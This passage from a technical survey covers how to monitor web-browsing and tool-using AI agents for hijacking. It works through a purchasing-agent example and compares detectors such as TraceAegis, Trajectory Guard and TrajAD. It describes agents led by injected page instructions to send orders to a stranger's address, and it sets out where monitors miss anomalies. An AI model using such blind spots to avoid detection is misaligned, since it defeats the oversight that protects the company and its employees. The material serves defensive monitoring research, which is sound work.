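| Order → End | 0.13 | Submit elsewhere → End | 4.75 |
| **Total** | **9.2** | **Total** | **23.3** |

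Under the chain, the deviant session is about 17,000 times less likely than the normal one. Moving to an outside site contributes 4.44 points, slightly less than putting something in the cart, so a first visit to a new supplier's catalogue would not raise an alert by itself. The first form submitted on the outside site contributes the most, so an investigator should look at it first.

The two scores of 4.75 are less reliable. Neither step occurred in the record, so both probabilities come entirely from smoothing. With α = 0.1, each step would score 7.69 and the session's total would be 29.2.

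A long session collects a high total even if every step is ordinary, so the monitor needs to correct for length. Dividing by the number of steps does this, but it lets ordinary visits mask unusual ones. The normal session averages 1.32 per step and the deviant one 3.33. If the agent read 33 more supplier pages in the deviant session, bringing it to a typical 40 visits, its average would fall to 0.74, below that of the normal session. *Trajectory Guard* had the same problem with averages. A better measure is the highest total over any four consecutive steps, which is 7.1 for the normal session and 21.1 for the deviant one, however many ordinary pages come before or after those steps.

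A chain over these steps still misses the order sent to a stranger's address, because a legitimate order has the same steps. The chain also doesn't count earlier events, so if the agent places an order, returns to reading and then places a second order that nobody requested, the only unusual step is the return to reading, which scores 3.6.

Letting the next step depend on the previous two or three steps helps with some of these cases but requires far more data. With six kinds of step and seven possible successors, the table has 42 entries if the chain uses one previous step, 252 if it uses two, and 1,512 if it uses three. *Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns Using Markov Chain Models* (2014) found that when people browse the web, longer histories add complexity faster than usefulness, at least at the level of individual pages.

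Some evidence suggests that simple chains suit AI agents as well. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fitted Markov chains to traces from seven agent frameworks, and a statistical test showed no significant mismatch in any of them. However, the test compared how many steps the agents took to finish, and a chain can predict that well while still being wrong about which step comes next. Neural models and learned rules can capture longer dependencies, but they need more data and computing power.

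Wang, Poskitt and colleagues use their chain to predict, from the current step, the probability that the agent will avoid a list of unsafe states. Their monitor intervenes when that probability falls too low. Adding warnings to a household agent's prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, but the agent completed only 80% as many tasks as before. They also tested the monitor on a driving system, but not on web browsing. For the purchasing agent, an unsafe state might be an order above the spending limit. The chain would then need to include the cart's value in each step.

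### Counts for a whole session

The next approach ignores the order of visits and summarises each session as a few numbers, such as the new sites opened, forms submitted, orders placed and kilobytes sent. For a single count, the usual measure is the z-score,

*z* = (*x* − μ) / σ,

where *x* is the session's count, μ is the average over past sessions and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. If sessions normally submit six forms with a standard deviation of two, a session with 12 forms has a z-score of 3.

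An isolation forest handles several counts at once. It takes a sample of sessions, picks one of the counts at random and cuts the sample in two at a random value of that count. It repeats this until each session is alone, and then builds many more such trees. As *AegisUI* (2026) explains, sessions that separate quickly are likely anomalies, and the method needs no labelled attacks. The score is

*s* = 2<sup>−*h*/*c*</sup>,

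where *h* is the average number of cuts needed to isolate the session and *c* is a constant that depends on the sample size (about 10.2 for 256 sessions).

Suppose one session in a sample of 256 sends 5,000 kilobytes and the others all send less than 60. When a cut is made on kilobytes sent, it falls between 60 and 5,000 about 99% of the time and isolates that session. Since each cut uses one of four counts at random, isolating the session takes about four cuts on average, for a score of 0.76. A session in the middle of the sample might take 12 cuts and score 0.44.

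This works because the odd session is in the sample. A forest trained only on past sessions places every cut within their ranges, so new sessions that send 100 kilobytes and 100 megabytes would get the same score if their other counts matched. The company should therefore include the new sessions when it builds the forest, or add a simple limit on each count.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) describes a system that uses an isolation forest to score the hourly activity of people, devices and services in a company's logs. The system raises an alert when an hour scores above 99.5% of the hours in the training data. At the same threshold, the purchasing agent's 1,000 daily sessions would raise about five alerts a day if nothing changed.

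Volumes also depend on when the agent works. Canale tested baselines for detecting data theft from databases and between sites, using logs that included large nightly backups. Baselines that compared each volume with the same hour on other days found 29 of 39 attacks and raised no false alarms. Baselines that ignored the hour found 24 and raised ten false alarms, all from the backups. If the purchasing agent places unusually large orders at the end of each month, its volumes then might need to be compared with those at the end of other months.

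Counts are least useful when an attack changes what the agent sends but not how much. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained classifiers on sessions in which agents called software tools. A classifier given only the tool names, the response lengths and a short code computed from the inputs reached an AUROC of 0.64. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The same type of classifier reached 0.917 when given the text of the inputs and responses.

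Even the version with the text caught only 37% of the attacks that changed only an input to a tool. Changing a delivery address is this kind of attack, so the monitor still needs to compare the address directly with the employee's request.

### Results on company logs

Canale compared three of these approaches on the same logs. The first used baselines for each person, device or service to flag unfamiliar destinations and unusual volumes. The second was the isolation forest. The third was a sequence model, close to a Markov chain, which flagged any event that was not among the ten most likely to follow the previous two events.

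The logs came from a simulation of a large technology company, a simulated set of employee records called CERT, and real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL), where a team of testers had staged attacks. CERT includes employees' web requests, but none of the logs records an AI agent's page visits.

| Method | Simulated company | CERT | LANL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines for each person, device or service | 56% found, 317 false alarms a day | 89% found, 291 a day | 37% found, 32,000 a day |
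| Isolation forest | 36% found, 270 a day | 17% found, 23 a day | 34% found, 3,700 a day |
| Sequence model | 58% found, 14,000 a day | 100% found, 12,399 a day | 18% found, 30,000 a day |

With thresholds set to allow only ten false alarms a day, no method detected more than 7% of the attacks in the simulated company. The per-entity baselines still detected 53% of the CERT attacks, but none of the three detected any attacks at LANL, even when Canale allowed 100 false alarms a day.

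A detection rate means little without the number of false alarms. The sequence model had a perfect detection rate on CERT, but it flagged more than 12,000 harmless events every day to find 70 simulated insiders.

LANL was difficult because, millions of times over the 58 days of records, its users legitimately logged in to machines they had never used before. The attackers' logins looked the same, so a baseline that flags first-time logins does little to separate attackers from legitimate users. The purchasing agent is a much easier case because only 0.5% of its visits go to new sites.

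### Research agents

Web agents that do research are closer to LANL. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to ten AI search products and collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. These citations show how widely the products' sources are scattered, though a product may also open pages that it never cites.

The chat service DeepSeek made 970 citations to 652 domains. At least 334 of those domains must have been cited exactly once, because with fewer the total would exceed 970. The Good-Turing estimate is at least 334 / 970, or 34%, compared with 0.5% for the purchasing agent. The same reasoning gives at least 13% for ChatGPT, which made 1,512 citations to 854 domains. The Chinese product Wenxin made 1,451 citations to only 265 domains, so a site list might suit it better.

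In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) audited four products with 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They found that the products cited a small set of domains repeatedly and many others only rarely.

In *LongSearchEval* (2026), research agents opened pages on an average of 4.73 to 9.16 different domains per task, depending on the model. If a third of those domains were new, checking visits against a list of known sites would raise roughly 1.5 to 3 alerts per task. Collecting more data would reduce these alerts only slowly, since each new question leads to different sources.

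Visit frequencies are also misleading for research agents, because a popular site may let anyone publish on it. Liu and colleagues tested 22 publishing platforms connected to domains that the products cited, and 15 made it fairly easy for a new user to open an account and post. Liu and colleagues then published articles about an invented concept, and eight of the ten products cited them within a week. A frequency baseline would give such a platform a low anomaly score, even if an attacker had written the page an hour earlier.

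A research agent's actions are more predictable than its destinations, because it mostly searches and reads. If it submitted only ten non-search forms in 40,000 visits, another such form would be a 1-in-4,000 event, with a score of about 12. The company can therefore leave site names out of the baseline and score site categories, actions and the amount of data sent. That amount should include the text of web addresses, since an agent can send data to a server by putting it in the address of a page it opens.

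This baseline would catch a research agent that starts to fill in payment forms, but not one that reads an irrelevant or malicious page and does nothing unusual afterwards. The monitor can judge whether a new page belongs to the task only by comparing the page with the task itself.

### One baseline or several

The company can build one baseline for each agent, for each type of task or for a group of similar agents. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends a separate baseline for every agent. It warns that generic thresholds produce either false alarms or missed detections, because a customer-support agent and a coding agent behave so differently. It suggests tracking outgoing email for the support agent and the commands run by the coding agent. Microsoft sells a monitoring service that also learns each agent's normal activity. The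 service flags spikes in an agent's logins and access to resources the agent does not usually use, but it runs these checks after the activity has occurred.

One baseline per agent is still too broad for the purchasing agent, which normally orders both gloves and laptops. A baseline for glove orders alone could flag a visit to a laptop supplier during a glove order. Some evidence suggests that tasks leave distinct enough traces to support separate baselines. *AgentSpy* (2026) summarises each run of an agent as the commands, files and network hosts it used, and these summaries distinguished different tasks in 92.2% of comparisons.

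Zavrak's experiments show a risk of narrow baselines. The classifier without access to the text scored 0.898 when the test included tasks from its training data, but only 0.64 on new tasks. It had largely learned which tools each task used. Similarly, a baseline built from glove orders is of little use when an employee first asks for a microscope. The company should test its baselines on types of task it didn't use to build them, or it will overestimate how well they handle new requests.

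Narrow baselines also have less data. If glove orders account for 50 sessions a day, their baseline grows by 2,000 visits a day instead of 40,000. A common compromise is to mix the narrow baseline with the broad one:

*P*(*s*) = λ*P*<sub>task</sub>(*s*) + (1 − λ)*P*<sub>all</sub>(*s*), with λ = *n*<sub>task</sub> / (*n*<sub>task</sub> + *m*).

*n*<sub>task</sub> is the number of past visits for this type of task, and *m* controls how quickly the narrow baseline outweighs the broad one. Suppose *m* is 1,000 and a laptop supplier receives 5% of all visits but none during glove orders. In the broad baseline, a visit to the supplier scores 4.3. After one day of glove orders, λ is 0.67 and the same visit scores 5.9 in a glove session, and after ten days it scores 8.7.

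Canale uses a stricter version for database volumes. If there are fewer than five past values for the same hour, the monitor falls back to other hours, then to other tables that the same user reads, and finally to other users of the same table.

Pooling visits from similar agents is most useful when each agent has little history. If the company ran a separate purchasing agent at each of 12 branches, a new branch's agent could start with the other branches' baseline. An agent that contacted a site none of the others visited would also stand out. But if all 12 agents had the same faulty setting, the visits it caused would look normal.

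The agents in a group also need to find their pages in the same way. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared four AI search engines and found that 317 of the 356 cited domains (89%) appeared in only one engine. If research agents use different search engines, a shared list of sites would therefore be mostly irrelevant to each of them. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that timing patterns also transferred poorly when they changed the agent framework.

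### Starting without a history

A new agent has no past visits to compare with, which is known as the cold start problem. A detector can handle this by withholding anomaly scores until it has enough data. *Behavioural anomaly*, a page in the documentation of the agent security tool grith, describes a filter that by default adds nothing to a call's risk score until the session has made 200 calls. The filter then looks for bursts of activity, unfamiliar hosts and new kinds of operation, using roughly the last five minutes for comparison. Each kind of anomaly adds 1 to 1.5 points to the score, and the filter can add at most 3 in total, so it cannot block a call on its own.

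This setting would work poorly for the purchasing agent. Its sessions have about 40 visits, so if each visit were one call, a session would end long before the filter became active. According to the documentation, the filter also tends to misfire when an agent legitimately switches between kinds of work, and the suggested remedy is to run each task separately. That reduces false alarms but makes sessions even shorter. A baseline that carries over between sessions avoids the problem of short sessions.

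Even a baseline of 200 visits can miss sites the agent regularly uses. A site that normally receives 1% of visits has a 13% chance of not appearing among them (0.99<sup>200</sup>), so the first visit to an ordinary supplier's site could raise an alert.

The Good-Turing estimate is also unreliable at this sample size. In a worked example, Vipulanandan and colleagues sorted 15 answers from a language model into six meanings, three of which occurred once. The estimated chance of a new meaning was 3 / 15, or 20%, close to the true value of 21%. If two or four meanings had occurred once, the estimate would have been 13% or 27%. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's expected squared error is at most about 0.62 / *n*, so its root-mean-square error is at most about 5.6 percentage points after 200 visits and 0.4 points after 40,000.

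Rare steps take the longest to learn and are often the ones that matter most. The purchasing agent submits a form elsewhere only 20 times a day. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues give a formula for the number of examples a Markov chain needs. Without the formula's allowance for errors that compound over a session, the company would need 137 such submissions to estimate the probabilities of what follows them to within five percentage points with 99% confidence. Collecting them would take about a week, whereas the agent reads 137 supplier pages within minutes. With the allowance included, the number needed is far higher. In their driving tests, the researchers used only 30 traces per scenario, which they acknowledge is well below the number needed for a formal guarantee.

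Another page of AWS guidance, *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent. For the purchasing agent, two weeks would provide 14,000 sessions and 560,000 visits, enough for all the methods described here. An agent that runs five sessions a day would have only 70 sessions after two weeks, so the number of sessions is a better guide than the number of days.

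Until then, the company can rely on its fixed rules, use a baseline from similar agents, or have the new agent run a few hundred typical requests on test copies of the suppliers' sites. Someone should review the first sessions by hand so that visits caused by a faulty setting or an early hijacking do not become part of the baseline.

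## Learning the normal order of steps

A Markov chain cannot connect an order with a request the agent received 30 visits earlier. Three detectors published between October 2025 and February 2026 learn from whole traces instead. TraceAegis turns past traces into rules, Trajectory Guard trains a small neural network to match traces with tasks, and TrajAD trains a language model on deliberately damaged traces. All three were designed for tool calls, the named functions that an agent invokes (such as `SubmitSpotPurchase`), and similar action steps. Only TrajAD's data include any web navigation.

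*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides detectors of this kind into two types. Some compare measurable signals with earlier runs or fixed patterns, while others use a language model to judge the behaviour against the task. TraceAegis uses both methods in turn.

### Rules recovered from past traces

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the tool calls that pass through a company's gateway. The method requires each tool's inputs, outputs and place in the sequence, but not the agent's prompts or reasoning. One of the test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up the accepted symptom keywords, asks for a recommendation and then fetches a checklist from each recommended department.

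A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may fetch the two checklists in either order. A detector that stored whole sequences would treat one of these orders as new. TraceAegis avoids this by giving every tool a level, initially its earliest position in any past trace. It then lowers levels until they never decrease from one step to the next in any past trace. In this example, the keyword tool is on level 1, the recommendation tool is on level 2 and both checklists are on level 3, so the order of the checklists does not matter.

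TraceAegis next splits each trace into execution units, which contain one tool from each level. The patient's trace becomes two units:

- keywords → recommendation → orthopaedics
- keywords → recommendation → psychiatry

A later patient who needs a new combination of departments still produces only familiar units.

A language model then writes a rule for each unit, stating the conditions under which it occurs. One trace might give "knee pain leads to orthopaedics" and another "arm pain leads to orthopaedics", and the model merges them into one rule that covers both symptoms. A new trace has to pass a structural check and then a semantic check. The structural check requires every unit in the trace to have appeared before. In the semantic check, a language model decides whether the conditions match the rule. If the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department,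 the trace passes the structural check but fails the semantic one.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues built a benchmark around this agent and a second one that files purchase requests at a car manufacturer. The benchmark includes 1,300 harmless traces and 300 abnormal ones for each agent. Half of the abnormal traces contain unseen, malicious sequences. The others follow a familiar sequence but have the wrong content, such as a supplier audit request sent to the equipment division.

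They report the results as F1 scores, calculated from precision (the share of alerts that are correct) and recall (another name for the detection rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. With a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1, F1 is 0.18, although the ordinary average is 0.5. The formula doesn't count harmless traces that the detector correctly leaves unflagged, so F1 depends on the share of test traces that are abnormal. If half are abnormal, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67.

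The table compares each language model working alone with the same model inside TraceAegis.

| Model | Clinic, alone | Clinic, TraceAegis | Procurement, alone | Procurement, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.670 | 0.897 | 0.543 | 0.922 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.906 |
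| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |

These scores and the reported accuracy are consistent with a test of 300 harmless and 300 abnormal traces for each setting. If so, TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 raised about 10 false alarms in the clinic and 21 in procurement, or 3.3% and 7% of the harmless traces. Precision would be much lower in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of all traces are abnormal.

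The rules sometimes add false alarms while catching more anomalies. In the clinic, GPT-OSS-120B alone found 233 of the 300 abnormal traces and raised about 6 false alarms. With the rules, it found 291 and raised about 23.

In the procurement test, TraceAegis caught all 150 unseen sequences with every model. Of the 150 familiar sequences with the wrong content, it caught 130 with DeepSeek-V3 and only 64 with Gemma. The structural check doesn't help detect wrong content in a familiar sequence, so the result depends on the language model that compares the conditions.

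The researchers also tested the system with each component removed in turn. DeepSeek-V3's F1 in the clinic fell from 0.965 to 0.756 without the levels and units, mostly because of false alarms, and to 0.908 without the behavioural rules. The units matter more because the rules depend on them. When the language model summarised whole traces, it merged visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into one muddled rule.

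Liu, Ruan and colleagues also tested TraceAegis in a red-team exercise, in which a technology company attacked its own systems. The targeted agent searches code for vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. TraceAegis found 132 of the 140 anomalies (94.3%) that the team had introduced into the agent's sequences of steps. In one anomaly, the agent wrote its report before verifying the findings. The researchers give no false alarm rate for this exercise, so the result shows only that TraceAegis recognised most departures from a very regular workflow.

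### Matching a trace with its task

*Trajectory Guard* turns each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Its developer, Laksh Advani, first tried averaging the embeddings of all the steps in a trace, but this diluted the effect of the bad steps.

As a simplified example of this dilution, suppose a single number describes each step, and normal steps vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A step with the value 4 is very unusual, but in a session of 40 visits it moves the average by only 4 / 40, or 0.1. The averages of normal sessions vary with a standard deviation of 1 / √40, or about 0.16, so the session with the unusual step looks ordinary.

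The best F1 from averaging was 0.69, only slightly better than the 0.63 that a detector would have scored by flagging all 1,836 test traces, 836 of which were abnormal. The isolation forest scored 0.53, below that baseline.

The final version has two connected parts. The first converts the task into a list of 128 numbers. The second reads the trace step by step and compresses it into another 128 numbers, from which a decoder tries to reconstruct the original steps. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the network performs:

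*L* = *L*<sub>match</sub> + 0.5 × *L*<sub>rebuild</sub>.

*L*<sub>rebuild</sub> is the average squared difference between the original step embeddings and the reconstructed ones. It teaches the network how steps normally follow one another, because a sequence unlike those in the training data is hard to rebuild. *L*<sub>match</sub> compares the task's distance from its own trace with its distance from another task's trace:

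*L*<sub>match</sub> = max(0, *d*<sub>own</sub> − *d*<sub>other</sub> + 1).

If a request for gloves is 0.4 from its own trace and 1.1 from the trace of a laptop order, the loss is 0.3. Training continues to widen the gap between these two distances until it is at least 1. On Advani's validation data, the network had an F1 of 0.82 with only the matching part, 0.75 with only the rebuilding part, and 0.92 with both.

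Advani trained the network on 5,752 normal traces and used GPT-5 to generate abnormal ones for the test. The network's F1 score was 0.88 on traces written as plain-language commands and 0.94 on structured tool calls. On the combined test, precision was 0.94 and recall was 0.91, which corresponds to about 49 false alarms per 1,000 harmless traces.

One LLM judge, Gemini Flash 1.5, did better, with an F1 of 0.95. An LLM judge is a language model asked to decide whether a trace is acceptable. The judges that Advani reached through an API (a connection to a provider's servers) took 557 to 735 milliseconds per trace, while *Trajectory Guard* took 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor and 161 on an ordinary processor. If the purchasing company checked a 40-visit session after every visit, the checks would add about 1.3 seconds in total with *Trajectory Guard* on a graphics processor and 22 to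 29 seconds with one of those judges.

The network performs worse on long traces, and a typical purchasing session has 40 visits. F1 was 0.96 for traces of two to five steps and 0.87 for those of 11 or more. The network stores every trace in just 128 numbers, whatever its length, so it reconstructs long but valid traces poorly and raises false alarms.

Advani also tested the detector on two outside collections, where it flagged 86% of 3,802 traces from security tests and 92% of 184 failed runs by groups of agents. Neither collection contained normal traces, a gap that *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) also lists in its comparison of such tests. The results therefore include no false alarm rate, and a detector that flagged every trace would have scored 100% on both collections.

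### Training on damaged traces

*TrajAD* aims for a detector that also identifies the first bad step, so that an agent can return to the point before it and try again. Training such a detector requires data in which the position of the error is known.

The developers began with 34,436 correct traces that had passed a check by another model. They damaged one step in each trace, usually from the middle, in one of three ways. Some changes introduced faulty reasoning or a wrong action that made the task fail. Others added loops and detours that did not affect the result. The remaining changes made the task impossible or already complete, and the agent continued anyway. A language model then wrote the rest of the trace to follow from the damaged step. This produced 31,742 abnormal traces, each paired with its original.

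The detector is Qwen3-4B, a small language model, fine-tuned on these traces. Given a task and a trace, it labels the trace normal or abnormal and, if abnormal, gives the number of the first bad step. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for normal and abnormal traces, was 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without this training.

Finding the bad step was harder. In early tests, models appeared to name the correct step about 71.5% of the time, but they often guessed the number without recognising the error. The developers therefore also required a roughly correct description of the error. On this stricter measure, the trained model scored 53.8%, and no untrained model exceeded 9.1%.

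In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a rule that always names the last step as the error, without reading the run. The rule was right 67% to 96% of the time in three of their collections of failed customer-service runs. In most of these runs, the agent gave up, and the error was labeled at that point. TrajAD's errors are more often in the middle, so a fair comparison would include a rule that always names a middle step.

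Detection transferred well to a new kind of task. On traces from simulated physical environments, a version trained without any such traces had a macro-F1 of 83.1%, compared with 83.8% for a version trained with them. It was much worse at finding the bad step, scoring 38.3% compared with 52.5%. More training data did not always help, as macro-F1 peaked at 85.3% with 50,000 traces and fell to 81.8% with the full set.

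In the purchasing company's case, an investigator could use the number of the bad step to decide which of 40 visits to open first. Returning to an earlier step is less useful on the web, because going back a page does not cancel an order. The detector also checks the trace at fixed intervals, so if it ran after every fifth visit, an order might go through before the next check.

### What synthetic anomalies can show

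Altered traces are useful for comparing detector designs because researchers know where each error is, can produce thousands of traces, and can give every detector the same test. This makes Advani's comparison of the two parts of the loss convincing.

A detector that finds altered traces is much less certain to find a hijacked agent. Advani asked GPT-5 for steps that were "syntactically plausible but semantically wrong", and used GPT-5's anomalies both to choose the alert threshold and to test the detector. The test therefore measures how well the detector finds the kind of bad step that GPT-5 generates, a circularity that Advani acknowledges. *TrajAD* has the same problem, since one procedure produced both its training and its test anomalies. Human reviewers agreed with 96.2% of the labels in a sample, which supports the labels but does not show that real agents fail in these ways.

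The procedure can also introduce differences unrelated to the error, such as length. In one of Advani's examples, a telecom task has four steps and its abnormal version has six, so counting steps would distinguish them. In TraceAegis's clinic data, harmless traces average 4.67 calls, those with unseen sequences 3.41, and those with familiar sequences but the wrong content 6.63. Liu, Ruan and colleagues compared TraceAegis with language models but not with a simple count of calls.

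Naagarajan and Streif built a detector from successful runs only and tested it on customer-service agents that failed without any visible error. Counting steps gave an AUROC of 0.716, where guessing gives 0.5. Comparing the text of a run with the text of successful runs gave only 0.551. Comparing the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, did best at 0.787, but a company that uses a model through an API usually cannot see them.

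The text method's score also depended on which model played the customer. With the same agent settings, AUROC was 0.805 when GPT-4o wrote the customer's messages and 0.547 when an openly available model wrote them. When a language model writes part of the test traces, some of a detector's score may therefore come from that model's style. TrajAD's abnormal traces carry this risk because a language model wrote everything after the damaged step.

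The alternative is to collect errors that agents make on their own. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026), which shares several authors with TrajAD, collected 31,264 runs of tool-using agents based on six models and checked them for problems such as ignoring an error message or saving something before resolving an ambiguity. Of the runs that completed their task, 9.3% contained such a problem, so a correct result is weak evidence that the steps were acceptable.

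The fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 0.729, lower than the scores on synthetic anomalies. Most of the gap may come from the low share of abnormal traces in the test, which was 14.8%. The detector found 81.3% of the abnormal traces and raised alarms on about 7.3% of the normal ones. If the test had equal numbers of normal and abnormal traces and these two rates stayed the same, precision would rise from 0.66 to 0.92 and F1 to 0.86. F1 scores from tests with different shares of abnormal traces are therefore not comparable.

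Natural errors still need labels, and here a language model labelled both the training and the test data. On a sample of 300 traces, its labels matched human judgments 93.3% of the time. Two people who labelled the sample independently agreed on 92.7%, so part of the remaining disagreement is over what counts as an anomaly. This ambiguity also makes instructions important. When GPT-5.4 was used as a judge without training, a written guide to the categories raised its F1 against the human labels from 0.286 to 0.557.

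### From tool calls to page visits

A browsing sequence can also be checked against earlier ones, but its tool names reveal less. A name such as `SubmitSpotPurchase` describes the action, whereas a web agent calls the same few browser tools on every page. The company would first have to convert the agent's visits into named steps, as it would for a Markov chain. A mistake in this conversion would affect every detector that uses those steps.

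Browsing also moves back and forth, which causes a problem for TraceAegis's levels. Suppose past sessions all go from login to search, item, cart and order, which puts the steps on levels 1 to 5. Then one session returns from the cart to the search page. Because levels may never decrease along a trace, the algorithm has to move the item page and the cart down to the level of the search page. The order moves to level 3, and the units become:

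- login → search → order
- login → item → order
- login → cart → order

The purchasing agent goes back from the cart to a supplier's pages in about 12% of cases, so the levels would merge on the first day. A session that logs in, opens a cart that someone else has filled and places the order without searching for anything would then pass the structural check. Later data would not separate the levels again, since the algorithm only lowers them. For the same reason, one hijacked session in the training data could permanently loosen the rules.

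The company could keep only the first visit of each kind before it recovers the levels. This preserves the usual sequence but hides repetitions, so the company would have to count repeat visits separately to catch a second order that nobody requested.

TraceAegis's semantic check could in principle connect an order with the employee's request, but the published version is lenient. The language model is instructed to accept a set of conditions if at least one item is similar, even if there are missing or additional items. An order with the right gloves and a stranger's delivery address might pass, so the monitor would still have to compare the addresses directly.

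*Agent-Sentry* (2026) addresses this case more directly by recording where each value in a tool call came from. A fast classifier uses these origins and the earlier calls to label the new call as allowed, blocked or ambiguous. Only ambiguous calls are checked further. The recorded origins would reveal a delivery address that came from a product review and not from the request, even if every page visit were normal. For browsing, the origins would have to come from the framework's trace.

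A detector that reads the pages in that trace can also read any instructions planted in them. TraceAegis gives the tools' responses to the language model that extracts its rules. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* tests a monitor that receives only the user's request, the tool names and their inputs, so injected text never reaches it as a tool response. However, such a monitor cannot tell what led the agent to an unexpected site.

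### Tests on browsing traces

Two projects tested detectors on traces of agents using websites, though neither detector learns a normal order of visits.

In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2025) used 733 traces from WebArena, a set of realistic test websites that includes a shop, a forum, a map service and GitLab. GPT-4o wrote 2,195 rules based on the traces, such as a ban on clicking "Delete" without a prior confirmation step. The researchers combined the traces and rules into about 60,000 pairs and fine-tuned a small language model to decide whether the trace in each pair broke the rule.

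Their model had an F1 of 87.6% and took 22.5 milliseconds per pair. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B scored slightly higher without special training (88.8%) but took 305 milliseconds. In a separate experiment, the researchers left one type of website out of the training data at a time. F1 averaged 93.2% on the familiar types and 90.9% on the one left out. This suggests that the ability to compare actions with a written rule transfers between sites, and that the purchasing company could use the model for its own rules. Most of the model's errors were missed violations, often of rules that depend on a running total, such as a spending limit, where a simple program can add up the cart more reliably.

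The rules in this test came from the traces, and a language model supplied most of the labels, so the test is still circular. In a check of 287 pairs, people agreed with 89.8% of the labels. The traces are also short, averaging 9.3 actions, and they describe each action in words without including how the page looked.

Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, asked people to label 2,264 actions from 558 traces of agents using websites and desktop programs. The annotators found that 1,000 of these actions did not serve the user's task. Of those, 562 followed an attacker's instructions, 210 were harmful mistakes and 228 were merely irrelevant, a category that includes opening unrelated websites. The attacks had succeeded against real agents in test environments, which makes them better evidence than steps inserted by a language model. The researchers created some of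 the mistakes by having agents carry out an unwanted goal separately and splicing the resulting actions into a normal trace.

The detector uses a language model to check each action before the agent performs it. A brief check passes obvious steps, and the rest get a longer analysis. With GPT-5.1 Thinking, precision was 89.9%, recall 76.8% and F1 82.8%. These figures imply about 86 false alarms on 1,264 acceptable actions, or 6.8%. At that rate, a harmless purchasing session with 40 visits would produce two or three false alarms. The rate might be lower in practice because the annotators removed uninformative steps such as waiting, and much of a purchasing session is routine.

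None of these detectors has been trained on the normal order of page visits in one set of browsing sessions and then tested on real deviations in another. The purchasing company could run this test itself, building the baseline from two weeks of sessions and measuring false alarms in the third week. To measure the detection rate, it could run the agent on test copies of suppliers' sites that contain injected instructions, then test the detector on the sessions in which the agent followed them. Newer models rarely follow such instructions, so collecting enough of these sessions might take many attempts or an older model, which may browse differently from the agent in use.

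## Deriving the expected sites from the task

A monitor can also work out the expected sites from the request, before the agent opens any page. This method needs no record of past sessions, so it works even the first time an employee asks for a microscope.

The idea applies the security principle of least privilege, which gives a user or program only the permissions its current work requires. Saltzer and Schroeder described it in 1975, but companies mostly granted permissions by role instead, because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and compute the permissions when someone assigns the work.

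The request "forty boxes of nitrile gloves, size M, by Friday" doesn't specify a website. To turn it into a scope, the purchasing company also needs its supplier list and rules. Suppose six of the 30 approved suppliers sell medical supplies, and each has a shop and a separate payment host.

| Sites | Read | Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six medical suppliers' shops | Yes | Search, fill a cart | They sell gloves |
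| Their payment hosts | Yes | Place one order | Orders finish there |
| Other companies' glove pages | Yes | No | Useful for comparing prices |
| The other 24 approved suppliers | No | No | They do not sell gloves |
| Everything else | No | No | Nothing in the request needs it |

The agent can act on 12 origins in this session. The request also limits the order to 40 boxes in size M, delivered to the employee's address.

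Even for this simple request, it is unclear whether "by Friday" justifies opening a courier's site to check delivery times. A fixed lookup table gives predictable answers but fails on requests its author did not foresee, while a language model can handle any wording but sometimes misinterprets it.

### Chrome's origin sets

The design that Parker published for Chrome in December 2025 builds the list during the session, one origin at a time. Chrome keeps two sets of origins for each task, which Parker calls Agent Origin Sets. The agent can receive content from read-only origins, and it can also click and type on read-writable ones. In the glove session, the design would work as follows:

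1. The planning model, which reads pages and chooses the agent's actions, proposes an origin such as `https://www.medsupply.example`.
2. A gating function decides whether the origin is relevant to the task. It receives no untrusted web content, so text planted on a page cannot reach it directly.
3. Chrome shows the model only content from origins in the sets. The supplier's page contains a frame from `ads.adnet.example`, which is in neither set, so the model never receives the advertisement.
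4. When the planning model chooses an origin that it cannot yet read, another model checks the origin's relevance before Chrome adds it and starts the navigation. Chrome makes the same check when a page moves to a new origin by itself, as the shop might when it opens `pay.medsupply.example`.
5. If the model wrote the address, a fixed rule also restricts it to known, public addresses.
6. Before each action, a model called the User Alignment Critic decides whether the action serves the user's goal.

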